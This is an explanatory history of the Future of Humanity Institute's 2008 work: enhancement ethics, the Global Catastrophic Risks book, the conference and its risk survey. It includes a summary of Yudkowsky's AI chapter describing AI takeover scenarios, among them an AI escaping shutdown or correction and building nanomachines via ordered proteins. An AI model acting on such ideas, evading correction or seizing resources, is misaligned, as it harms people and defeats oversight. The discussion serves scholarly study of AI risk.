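# The Future of Humanity Institute in 2008: the Global Catastrophic Risks book and conference, and the brain emulation roadmap

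## The institute, its ENHANCE project and its first achievements report

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a small research group at Oxford University that studied humanity's long-term prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. Its members, many of them philosophers, worked on subjects that few academics studied at the time, such as human extinction and the use of drugs or genetic changes to raise intelligence.

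Several of FHI's early projects were published or ended in 2008. The institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in July, and a book of the same name, edited by Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, came out in September. FHI also published a technical roadmap for emulating a human brain in software. It finished its part in ENHANCE, a European project on the ethics of human enhancement, the use of technology to raise capacities such as memory or attention beyond what health requires.

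A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being worldwide, whether or not humanity survives. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people and left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

### A three-year institute

FHI owed its start to James Martin, a technology entrepreneur who gave Oxford $100 million to set up a school of research institutes, according to the James Martin 21st Century School's *Spring Newsletter* (2009). In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) puts the School's first round of support for FHI at £1.3 million, spread over 2006 to 2012. The university had set FHI up for only three years, so its original term was due to end in 2008.

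Sandberg counted three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, an online chronology, lists four who arrived in 2006: Sandberg himself, a neuroscientist; Rebecca Roache, who worked on the ethics of enhancement; Rafaela Hillerbrand, on decisions under risk; and Nicholas Shackel, on theoretical ethics. The counts may differ because not all four were on the institute's payroll. The researchers shared offices with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, and the institute described itself on its website as part of both Martin's School and the university's Philosophy Faculty.

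At FHI's opening event, Bostrom said the institute would work on human enhancement, global catastrophic risks and better methods for thinking about large questions. The work on methods had a practical motive. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), which he circulated in draft in 2007, Bostrom argued that people's assumptions about the future already shape private choices and public policy, sometimes with very bad results, and so deserve the care that scholars give to other beliefs. FHI's first website said the institute aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". It planned to do this with four or five people and roughly £200,000 a year.

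### The achievements report of July 2007

FHI published its first achievements report on 18 July 2007. It covers November 2005 to July 2007, so it includes none of the 2008 work, but it is the best available measure of the group that later did that work. Sandberg gives its totals as 40 journal papers with another 32 in preparation, 43 articles and book chapters, 5 books, and 20 reprints and translations.

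That is a great deal for so few people in twenty months. But the totals measure only volume, and Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of the research may have been done to satisfy grants.

In a comment on Kaj Sotala's LessWrong post *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, a reader later quoted FHI's budgets as £203,665 for the year from November 2005 and £263,113 for the following year. The commenter was puzzled that FHI had apparently spent only £135,815 of the second sum. That figure probably didn't cover the whole year, because FHI published the achievements report about four months before the budget year ended.

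Two later documents are easy to confuse with this one.

| Document | Period | Issued |
|---|---|---|
| First achievements report | November 2005 to July 2007 | 18 July 2007 |
| Annual report | October 2008 to September 2009 | probably September 2009 |
| Later achievements report | 2008 to 2010 | probably 2010 |

Some copies of Wikipedia's *Future of Humanity Institute* article attach the July 2007 date to the report for 2008 to 2010, which is impossible.

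The annual report lists donations from three unnamed philanthropists (£161,308, £13,435 and £9,392), £46,072 from the Bright Horizons Foundation and £780 from others, totalling about £231,000. FHI described its budget as roughly half School money and half philanthropy, so a LessWrong commenter doubled the donations and estimated the total at £462,000, or about $711,000. FHI did not publish that figure. If it is roughly right, FHI's income had grown by three quarters since 2007, and private donors had come to provide about as much as Martin's School.

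To find out where a donation would do more good, Sotala compared FHI's output for 2008 to 2010 with that of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), an independent American organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. FHI's later achievements report highlighted 22 journal articles, which had been cited 59 times by then, and mentioned 34 book chapters and 95 talks. SIAI had 15 papers, which had been cited once in total. It also had about a million words of online essays on rationality by its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and LessWrong, which had drawn over a million visitors by the end of 2010. Both organisations claimed credit for LessWrong, but Sotala counted it as SIAI's. SIAI's revenue was $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009. Each organisation had two or three paid researchers for much of the period.

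Sotala judged FHI's record more impressive overall but allowed that the essays might matter more than both groups' papers combined. Citations could not settle that question, because they take years to accumulate and journal papers don't cite forums. They do show that FHI's most visible academic success at the end of the decade was its enhancement work. Of the 59 citations, 39 went to Bostrom and Sandberg's survey of cognitive enhancement, and the next paper had five. The brain emulation roadmap, which Sotala added because FHI had left it out of the report, had 15. The books and events that Sotala took from the report also don't include the catastrophic risks book or the July conference.

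### ENHANCE

Sandberg calls ENHANCE FHI's first major project. It ran from 2006 to 2008, funded by the European Union's Sixth Framework Programme, the EU's main research fund at the time, under a call for work on "deepening the understanding of ethical issues". Bristol coordinated it, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The project studied technologies that doctors had developed to treat illness and that healthy people might use to think better, feel happier, perform better in sport or live longer. The applicants called these "dual-use" technologies, a phrase that more often refers to civilian and military uses. They promised to document the science, evaluate it ethically, help policymakers and inform the public.

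FHI and the Uehiro Centre together handled Oxford's share of the project, which was cognition. A March 2006 blog post, *EU ENHANCE project*, describes FHI's assignment as the ethics of cognitive enhancement and calls it amazing that the EU, of all bodies, was so far ahead on the subject. Sandberg built the project's website that month. His 2007 reports for the project covered definitions of enhancement, the available technologies and the ethical questions they raise, according to the summary in *Reports from ENHANCE Project* (Sandberg 2007).

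He also helped to organise ENHANCE workshops on cognition on 4 May 2006 and on 27 and 28 March 2007. The March dates fall within those of a larger public meeting in Stockholm, held from the 27th to the 30th and organised by the Stockholm Bioethics Centre and the Uehiro Centre. Stockholm University's press release for the meeting, *Enhancing Human Capacities*, names no year, but 2007 fits. Bostrom spoke there, as did the philosophers John Harris, Julian Savulescu and Torbjörn Tännsjö. Ruud ter Meulen of Bristol coordinated the ENHANCE project. Questions on the meeting's programme included whether anyone can draw a non-arbitrary line between therapy and enhancement, and whether there might be a duty to correct the unfairness of the genetic lottery, even in professional sport.

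Ter Meulen, Savulescu and Guy Kahane later edited a book, also called *Enhancing Human Capacities* (2011). Most of its chapters came out of ENHANCE, according to the bookseller Schweitzer Online. Savulescu and Bostrom edited another volume, *Human Enhancement* (2009). Their introduction, *Human Enhancement Ethics*, observed that the subject had grown into a major topic of applied ethics. Two arguments from FHI's enhancement work try to make progress on a dispute in which each side tends to start from a feeling about what is natural.

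### The reversal test

Bostrom and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, published *The Reversal Test* in the journal *Ethics* in July 2006. They asked how much status quo bias contributes to the belief that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. Status quo bias is the tendency to prefer the existing state of affairs simply because it exists.

Psychologists have documented the bias well. In one experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a questionnaire and were then offered a swap. About nine in ten kept what they had. Because the gifts were assigned at random, one would expect about half the students to have preferred the other gift.

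The test works on any quantity that could go up or down, such as average intelligence. Someone who thinks an increase would be bad, and that a decrease would be bad too, is committed to the view that the present level is the best, or at least better than anything near it. This could be true, but there are many possible levels and no obvious reason why the present one should be the best, so the objector needs to explain why it is. If the objector doesn't, Bostrom and Ord say, there is reason to suspect bias. The test shifts the burden of proof but does not show that an increase would be good.

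An objector can often meet that burden. Change itself has costs. The United States might do well to keep its customary measures because switching would be expensive, even though the metric system is better. Change also brings risks that nobody can foresee. A person could oppose both higher and lower intelligence on these grounds without being biased.

Bostrom and Ord reply with a second version of the test, which they call the double reversal test. They imagine that a hazardous chemical has got into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, there is no other water, and it will cause mild brain damage in the whole population. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by enough to cancel the damage. It seems clear that people should take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear from the water. The therapy's effect will remain, so if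 nobody does anything, people will become more intelligent than they were before the accident. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should then add fresh poison to the water to keep their intelligence where it has always been.

Hardly anyone will answer yes. Yet leaving the water clean has the same result as giving the therapy to a population that was never poisoned. Anyone who accepts the therapy at the start and refuses the poison at the end has therefore chosen higher intelligence over the old level. The story is persuasive because "status quo" has two meanings that usually go together, the present level of intelligence and the course events will take if nobody interferes. A bias towards the present level supports taking the therapy, and a bias towards not interfering supports leaving the water alone.

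The story answers much of the objection about costs and risks, since a society that feared the upheaval of higher intelligence would have the same reason to use the poison. It is weaker on the risks of the enhancement itself, because the therapy in the story is safe by stipulation and everybody receives it, while a real drug has side effects and perhaps a price that only some can pay. Bostrom and Ord also considered only consequences, so a critic who thinks it wrong in itself to redesign human beings can refuse both the poison and the enhancement. Within those limits the argument is strong, because it makes it hard to maintain that more intelligence would be bad and leaves the objector to argue about particular ways of getting it.

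### The evolutionary heuristic

One answer to the reversal test is that human intelligence may be near its best level because natural selection put it there. Bostrom and Sandberg examined this idea in *The Wisdom of Nature*, a chapter of *Human Enhancement*.

Bostrom and Sandberg began by accepting much of it. The human body is extremely complex and nobody fully understands it, and they compared an enhancer to an amateur who tinkers with a master engineer's work. Most changes will do harm. Anyone who proposes an enhancement should therefore explain why, if it would be an improvement, people have not already evolved that way. They sorted the satisfactory answers into three kinds.

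- **Changed trade-offs.** The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about a fifth of its energy. For ancestors who often went hungry, a brain that burned more fuel could have been fatal. For people with cheap food the same cost is trivial, and a change that was a bad bargain then may be a good one now.
- **Different values.** Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, and people want other things as well. Contraception reduces the number of a person's descendants, and many people consider it a blessing.
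- **Limits on what evolution can do.** Selection cannot plan ahead or use materials that cells cannot make, and it can get stuck. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease. Sexual reproduction cannot give everyone exactly one copy, so where malaria is common some children go on inheriting two.

If a proposal fits none of these, it most likely has a hidden drawback, and its backers should be wary. A drug that improves memory, for example, looks promising under the heuristic if its only drawback is that the brain uses more sugar. But if it works by stopping people from forgetting trivial things, and such forgetting helps them to think, the drug is unlikely to be worthwhile, because that trade-off has not changed since the Stone Age.

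Plausible stories about ancestral life are easy to invent. An enthusiast could find a changed trade-off behind almost any pill, and the question would then rule out almost nothing.

Bostrom and Sandberg meant the heuristic as a way of choosing candidates for research, which would still go through the usual trials, and that weakens the criticism. A good answer also makes a testable claim. If someone says that a drug's only drawback is that it uses more energy, researchers can measure how much energy people use when they take it. This defence works well for interventions with quick and measurable effects, but less well for genetic changes whose drawbacks might take decades to appear, or for effects on how people live together, where no ordinary trial would catch the mistake. In those cases, people have to rely on the heuristic more than they should rely on informed guesswork. It is still better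 than both "nature knows best" and its opposite, because the two sides can use it to work out what they would need to find out.

### Grant work and chosen work

FHI's members had mixed feelings about projects like ENHANCE. Sandberg recalls that they aimed to produce the "deliverables" the grant required while protecting space for the questions that really interested them. They felt under pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic, and outside faculty on appointment panels had a say in whom they hired.

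Bostrom made the same point when LessWrong readers asked why so few of FHI's staff worked on the risks of AI. He wrote that much of this spread across topics came from a lack of unrestricted funds. Without enough private money, "we have to chase academic funding pots", which meant doing some work less relevant to the problems he thought important. He added that it would be unfortunate if donors then held that work against FHI.

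As a director addressing potential donors, he had good reason to blame the funding. Others thought that recruitment mattered too. Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the same discussion, estimated that a two-year postdoctoral post cost about $200,000 and guessed that FHI found one person of Sandberg's or Ord's quality in every two or three hires. With more money, FHI could have hired more researchers, though not always ones who wanted to study catastrophe. The grant work also had some value, since the cognitive enhancement survey was for some years FHI's best-known work.

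The enhancement work wound down around 2010. Sandberg says this was because the philosophers in the debate had settled into fixed positions, and because enhancement's likely effects over the coming years had begun to look minor compared with catastrophic risks and AI. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. By then FHI had held its first conference on AI, in January 2011, and hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on the technical side of AI safety.

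FHI eventually received unrestricted money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which granted it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and it grew to about 40 people. But much of the larger grant went unspent, because the Philosophy Faculty had limited capacity to process appointments and then, in 2020, stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames a slow suffocation by bureaucracy, and admits that he and his colleagues had neglected university politics. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* instead attributes the closure to internal troubles in 2023, including a controversy over Bostrom. The controversy may have influenced the final decision, but the hiring freeze had begun three years earlier.

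## The book Global Catastrophic Risks and its chapter on artificial intelligence

The plan for the book predates FHI and goes back to 2004, when Ćirković, who worked at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, spent some time in Oxford. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008) contains 22 chapters by 25 authors. FHI launched it at its July 2008 conference.

Eight background chapters follow the editors' introduction, on subjects from the death of the last stars to the way insurers price rare losses. The editors sorted the other thirteen chapters into risks from nature (super-volcanoes, asteroids and exploding stars), risks from unintended consequences (climate change, pandemics, AI, physics experiments and social collapse) and risks from hostile acts (nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biological weapons, nanotechnology and totalitarian government). Bostrom and Ćirković admit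 that this sorting is often fairly arbitrary. An earthquake is a natural event, for example, but its death toll depends largely on what people have built and where.

The book's authors include Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, who asked whether particle accelerators could destroy the Earth, and Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, who wrote on public policy. In the foreword, the cosmologist Martin Rees worried mainly that biotechnology and computing would soon let a few people, or even one person, do worldwide damage.

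### Where the editors drew the line

Bostrom and Ćirković define a global catastrophe loosely. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, is too small to count. One that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion does count, even if some region escapes it. They leave open whether disasters between these levels count. Global catastrophes are not rare in history by this standard. The editors list the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and the influenza of 1918, among others.

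They describe the severity of a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects them) and its probability. Their chart of the first two has examples like these:

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | warming by 0.001 °C | Spanish flu | ageing (with a question mark) |
| Local | one extra car in traffic | a national recession | genocide |
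| Personal | loss of one hair | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |

The editors put a trans-generational row above the global one, for harm that also reaches everyone who might live later. On this chart, global catastrophic risks are at least global and at least endurable, and existential risks are both trans-generational and terminal. The editors single out existential risks because nobody could learn from one such disaster and do better next time.

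Global Catastrophic Risks covers subjects as different as asteroids and dictators, and its editors acknowledge the odd mix with a joke about a volume on gardening, matrix algebra and the history of Byzantium. They justify the range by arguing that different disasters often do their damage in the same way. A large asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would all fill the air with soot or dust, cool the climate and ruin harvests. The world then held about two months' supply of grain, and a larger stockpile would help after any of the three. This is a good argument for studying those risks together, but it is weaker for AI or particle accelerators, where stored grain would not help.

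Seth Baum (2009), in a review for the journal *Risk Analysis*, called the book an invaluable resource for anyone working on the subject. He also found that several chapters lacked references and that some were clearly more authoritative than others. He wanted additional chapters on biodiversity loss and on methods for getting estimates from experts, and he hoped for a second volume on what to do about the risks. Baum was a sympathetic reader who agreed that no subject was more important, and he later co-founded a research institute devoted to it. He particularly welcomed the chapters on AI and nanotechnology because few institutions supported research on either.

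Baum also concluded from the book that natural risks are much less likely than risks that people help cause. Much of the evidence for that comes from the geological record, and one of the background chapters gives a reason to be careful with it.

### What survivors cannot see

Scientists often estimate how common a kind of disaster is by counting past cases. In his own chapter, Ćirković explains why this fails when the disaster is bad enough to kill everyone who might have done the counting. An observation selection effect biases the evidence, because somebody had to survive to collect it.

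Imagine 1,000 planets on which intelligent life is on its way to evolving. During some long period a disaster strikes half of them, and on nine in ten of the stricken planets it ends the line that would have led to intelligence. That leaves 500 planets that escaped and 50 that recovered. Observers eventually appear on all 550, and only 50 of them, about 9%, find a disaster in their past. The true risk was 50%. In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance of surviving it, the share of observers who find one in their record is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). (Ćirković first introduces Q as the chance of extinction, but his formula works only if it is the chance of survival.)

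The size of the error depends on how deadly the disaster is. If nine in ten of the planets it struck had recovered, 47% of observers would find a disaster in their past, which is close to the true rate. If none had recovered, no observer would find one, so a clean record would provide no evidence about the risk.

Ćirković applied this to a 1983 paper by Piet Hut and Martin Rees, who also wrote the book's foreword. Hut and Rees had considered whether a particle accelerator could make empty space collapse into a different state, which would destroy everything in reach. They thought it could not, because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at far higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without any such effect. But all observers would find no such disaster in their own past, however common it was. This does not mean that accelerators are dangerous, and the cosmic-ray evidence is still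 reassuring about accidents that would destroy only one planet, since astronomers can see that other bodies have survived the same bombardment.

The first of Yudkowsky's two chapters reviews psychologists' research on errors of judgement. In the most relevant study, researchers asked three groups of people how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. They told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seem to picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and choose an amount based on how that image makes them feel, so the number of birds hardly affects their answer.

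Yudkowsky took this as a warning about how people respond to a disaster that might kill billions. Some studies he cites found the same weakness when human lives were at risk, though it was not always as extreme. In one, people offered about four times as much money to remove a risk 600 times as large. In his draft *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) remarked that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so if it happens "it will probably be by mistake". His other chapter describes how such a mistake might happen.

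### Minds that are not human

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* takes up 38 pages of the book. Yudkowsky had a draft by August 2006 and was still revising it in 2007. The editors did not consider AI an "ongoing or imminent" danger, but they said it was arguably the main challenge facing humanity in the long run.

Yudkowsky begins with the habit of imagining machines as people. Old science fiction magazines had covers showing a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. To the artist the woman simply was attractive, so he or she presumably never asked why a giant insect would find her so. Yudkowsky believes that people make the same mistake when they assume that an AI would resent its makers or be grateful to them.

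Human beings can guess at each other's feelings because evolution gave their brains a shared design. If an adaptation needs ten independent genes, and each gene is present in half the population, only one individual in 1,024 has all ten. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only from genes that nearly everyone in a species already has. This constraint doesn't apply to AI, and Yudkowsky writes that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

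It follows that nobody can work out what "AIs" in general will want. He mocks the attempt with what he calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, the argument that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. The argument leaves out any reason why a superintelligence would want to bake them. Predictions that AI will wipe out humanity or cure human diseases often skip the same step.

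Yudkowsky prefers to think of an intelligent machine as a process that steers the world towards a particular outcome. Someone who plays chess against a much better player cannot predict the moves but can predict who will win. Similarly, people could not predict everything a very capable AI would do, but they could expect it to achieve its goal. If that goal left out human beings, they would be in danger even if the AI did not hate them, because "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

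Yudkowsky uses the name Friendly AI for an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way, and he also wrote a long design study of it, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. A common objection is that a sufficiently clever machine could rewrite its own code and discard any goal its makers gave it. Yudkowsky replies that the ability to change its goals would not give it a reason to do so. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people live. An AI that cared about people would have the same reason to leave that part of its code alone. It might still change its goals by accident, but he hoped that something like mathematical proof could rule this out.

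### Two ways to fail

Yudkowsky divides the possible failures into philosophical ones, where the makers aim at the wrong thing, and technical ones, where the AI does not do what they meant.

His example of a philosophical failure is an AI programmed to bring about communism, or any other favourite political system. The early communists believed that their system would make people happier and richer, and they were wrong about the facts. An AI with communism as its fixed goal could never correct that error, because its goal would not include the happiness and wealth that communism was meant to produce. He compares this with an AI built before Copernicus. If its programmers had taught it how to learn from evidence, it could discover that the Earth goes round the Sun, even though they believed the opposite.

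He illustrates technical failure with a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network (a program that learns from examples) to spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set and tested it on the rest, and it classified every test photograph correctly. The Pentagon then tried it and found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

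The story may well not be true, as Yudkowsky says in a footnote. People often repeat it as fact, but he could find no first-hand report. It is best read as an illustration, and its point holds even if the events never happened, because many different rules can fit the same examples, and a test drawn from the same photographs cannot show which rule the program has learned.

He used the story against Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had proposed giving intelligent machines a love of human happiness by training them to recognise it in faces, voices and body language. Such a machine might behave well while it was weak and could obtain smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, it might cover the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard objected that the tank comparison does not hold for learning by reward in general. In his design, people's expressions of agreement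 would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness. That would catch some errors early on, but it leaves open Yudkowsky's question of what happens when the machine can influence the people who are supposed to correct it.

Yudkowsky argues that a machine this intelligent could know what its makers had meant and still not do it. Its code determines how it acts, and it does not review that code and send it back if there is a mistake. It will care about its makers' intentions only if they have managed to write that into the code.

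### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky doubted that programmers could reduce these problems by watching an AI grow slowly and repairing it as they went. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good had suggested that a machine able to improve its own design would get better at improving it and so leave human intelligence far behind, which he called an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to show how a slow-moving field could produce a sudden result.

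In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of uranium and graphite in a squash court in Chicago, one layer at a time. A reaction dies out if k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, is below 1. When k is 0.9994, one fission leads on average to a chain of about 1,700 before the reaction stops. On 2 December the pile reached a k of 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down.

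The physicists' small, gradual change in k had produced a qualitative change in the reaction. Yudkowsky thought that AI might cross a similar threshold, when each improvement a machine made to itself led on average to slightly more than one further improvement. He warned against confusing the speed of research with the speed of the thing being studied, since the reactions inside the pile ran at the speed of neutrons even though physicists had taken years to build it.

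The comparison shows that a sudden jump is possible but gives little reason to think it likely. Neutrons are all alike, but each improvement to a mind may be harder to find than the last, which would pull k back below 1. Fermi had also calculated in advance which layer would bring the pile to the critical point, and nobody can do that for AI. Yudkowsky had other grounds for expecting a jump. Human ancestors went from living in caves to building skyscrapers without any sudden growth in the brain, and an AI that showed promise might quickly acquire far more hardware. He admitted that he could not calculate this precisely but still thought sharp jumps more likely than not. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quoted Sandberg of FHI, who had reviewed the mathematical models of technological growth in 2010 and found "a notable lack" of any that explained how an intelligence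 explosion could occur.

If a jump did come, the first AI to make it might determine what happened afterwards. Yudkowsky calculated that a mind running a million times faster than a brain would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Such a mind might design proteins, order them by email from a commercial laboratory and use them to build tiny machines within about a week. He offered this as only one path he could imagine, but he concluded that no safety plan should rely on people being able to switch such an AI off or rewrite it. People would have to work out how to make it friendly before anyone could build it, and get it right the first time. A friendly superintelligence could also help with almost every other danger in the book.

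### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a research associate of FHI, wrote the book's chapter on social collapse. In November 2008 he began a long debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson accepted that technology could change the world's rate of growth, but he doubted that one small team or one machine could race ahead of everyone else.

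He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving tools. It keeps its inventions to itself and uses each generation to build the next, until it can take over most of the world's industries. Few investors would believe in such a plan, but Hanson thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could astonish an audience with demonstrations of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later he lost most of his funding and the team broke up.

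Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed a crucial idea. In his view, useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also expected information to leak between competitors, making it hard for any of them to stay far ahead.

Yudkowsky accepted the factors Hanson listed but added one he called "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or design. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A better computer mouse helps an engineer work but doesn't change the engineer's brain. An AI that rewrote its own code would be improving its ability to make further improvements.

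This difference is real, so Engelbart's failure cannot settle the question. But the reply explains the failure only in hindsight. It gives no way to tell how much feedback is enough, or whether an AI would still need those thousands of small insights from elsewhere. Hanson had the stronger argument about how new technology usually spreads, but Yudkowsky had a reason to think that AI might be unusual.

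### What the chapter foresaw and missed

Several of Yudkowsky's warnings have held up. He wrote that better hardware would let people build AI with less understanding of how it worked. He complained that neural networks were opaque, and feared that the field would end up with powerful, widely available techniques that were no good for building friendly AI. Today's leading AI systems are very large neural networks, and their makers cannot fully explain how they reach their answers. Developers can train them to behave well most of the time, but cannot give anything like the proof Yudkowsky wanted.

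Yudkowsky was less successful in predicting how AI would arrive. He compared early researchers' faith in neural networks to alchemy, but neural networks succeeded. He also thought the necessary computers were already everywhere and the world lacked only the knowledge to build dangerous AI, so he saw little use in controlling supercomputers. However, the leading systems depend on huge data centres, which are much easier for a government to find than an idea. He treated the range of human ability as a small dot on a much longer scale, but AI has spent years within that range, writing fluent prose while failing at puzzles that children can solve.

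Self-improvement has begun, though in a more ordinary form than Yudkowsky imagined. AI systems now write code and run experiments for the companies that develop their successors. People still direct much of this work, and progress has taken months and years, not weeks. Several companies have stayed close to one another, partly because ideas leak between them, as Hanson expected. So far this supports Hanson's doubt that a small team could pull far ahead of the rest. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI could do all of the research without people, the situation that most worried Yudkowsky.

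His view of what to do has changed. In 2008 he dismissed any plan that needed everyone to give up a technology, and put his hopes in building a friendly AI first. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page on the book's website, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, asks people who want cures for disease to pursue them by other methods, and to give "as wide a berth as possible" to anything that brings superintelligence closer.

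## The July 2008 conference, its survey and the policy workshop

FHI launched the book on the first evening of its conference, which ran from 17 to 20 July 2008 at Oxford's Saïd Business School. The bioethicist James Hughes (2008) wrote in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* that Bostrom and Ćirković wanted to bring some of the book's contributors together. Most of the speakers had written chapters.

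Sir Crispin Tickell, a former British diplomat, gave the keynote lecture. In his summary in the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), he warned that the human impact on the Earth could become unsustainable within a few generations. He thought most of the problems had solutions, but only if people radically changed their ideas about global governance. The programme of the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference (2008) groups the other talks into four themes, roughly as follows.

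| Theme | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Contexts | rare disasters and public policy, clear thinking, particle physics, beliefs about the end of the world, insurance, biodiversity, social collapse |
| Nature | asteroids and comets, exploding stars, the death of the universe, the influenza of 1918, biotechnology |
| Hostile acts | nuclear war, nuclear terrorism |
| Unintended consequences | AI, nanotechnology, errors in risk estimates, climate change |

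AI was a small part of the conference. Yudkowsky gave two of the 21 lectures, and only the one on Sunday morning was about AI. It lasted 50 minutes and covered much of the same ground as his chapter. His other lecture was about thinking of catastrophe as an engineering problem rather than a story. Two lectures were solely about comets and asteroids. A notice for Bostrom and Ćirković's conference lists topics from supernovae to the insurance industry, but not AI.

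Several speakers asked why societies prepare so badly for the worst disasters. Jonathan Wiener contrasted them with familiar problems such as pollution, which give visible warnings and let people learn from their mistakes. Hanson pointed out that very large wars and earthquakes are rare but so destructive that they account for most of the expected harm. He argued that anyone who worries about war should therefore worry most about one that kills nearly everyone, and he suggested building refuges from which a few survivors could start again. Sandberg liked the idea in his blog post about the week, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), but noted that refuges would have visible costs and little visible benefit. He thought it might be better to make sure that nomads in remote places could go on supporting themselves.

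### The survey

During the conference, participants were asked in an informal questionnaire for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*.

| Risk before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
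| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

Unusually, the AI medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are both 5%, which suggests that respondents thought an AI that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone. For a natural pandemic, the median for extinction is a hundredth of the median for a billion deaths.

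The 19% cannot be calculated from the other rows. If the eight risks were independent, the chance of avoiding extinction from all of them would be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997, or about 0.836, which leaves a 16.4% chance of extinction, not far below 19%. But the categories overlap, since nuclear war is a kind of war and armies might use nanotechnology weapons in a war. Counting nuclear war and nanotechnology weapons only under "all wars" lowers the result to about 11%.

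In any case, medians do not combine in this way. Suppose three people each give a different disaster a 30% chance of causing extinction and give the other two disasters no chance. The median for every disaster is then zero, although all three people think there is a 30% chance of extinction.

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, and if some of those meant zero, the medians are too high. They also expected several biases. People tend to give a danger a higher total probability when a list splits it into parts, and they overrate whatever comes easily to mind. In his blog post, Sandberg wrote that asking people for likelihoods invites "cognitive biases, politics and mixing up probability with concern".

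The two authors do not state how many people answered. Respondents added climate change, asteroids, a totalitarian world government and dangers nobody has thought of yet to the list of risks. When asked what they would tell policymakers, several recommended nuclear disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to threaten humanity's survival. Some would have avoided funding AI and nanotechnology, while others wanted crash programmes to get them into the right hands first.

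Writers have often quoted the 19% figure since then, usually as the experts' estimate of the chance of human extinction this century. It is a single number that answers a common question, and few other surveys existed at the time. But it came from an unknown number of people who had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, and an expert on comets, for example, has no special knowledge of nanotechnology.

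### Later estimates

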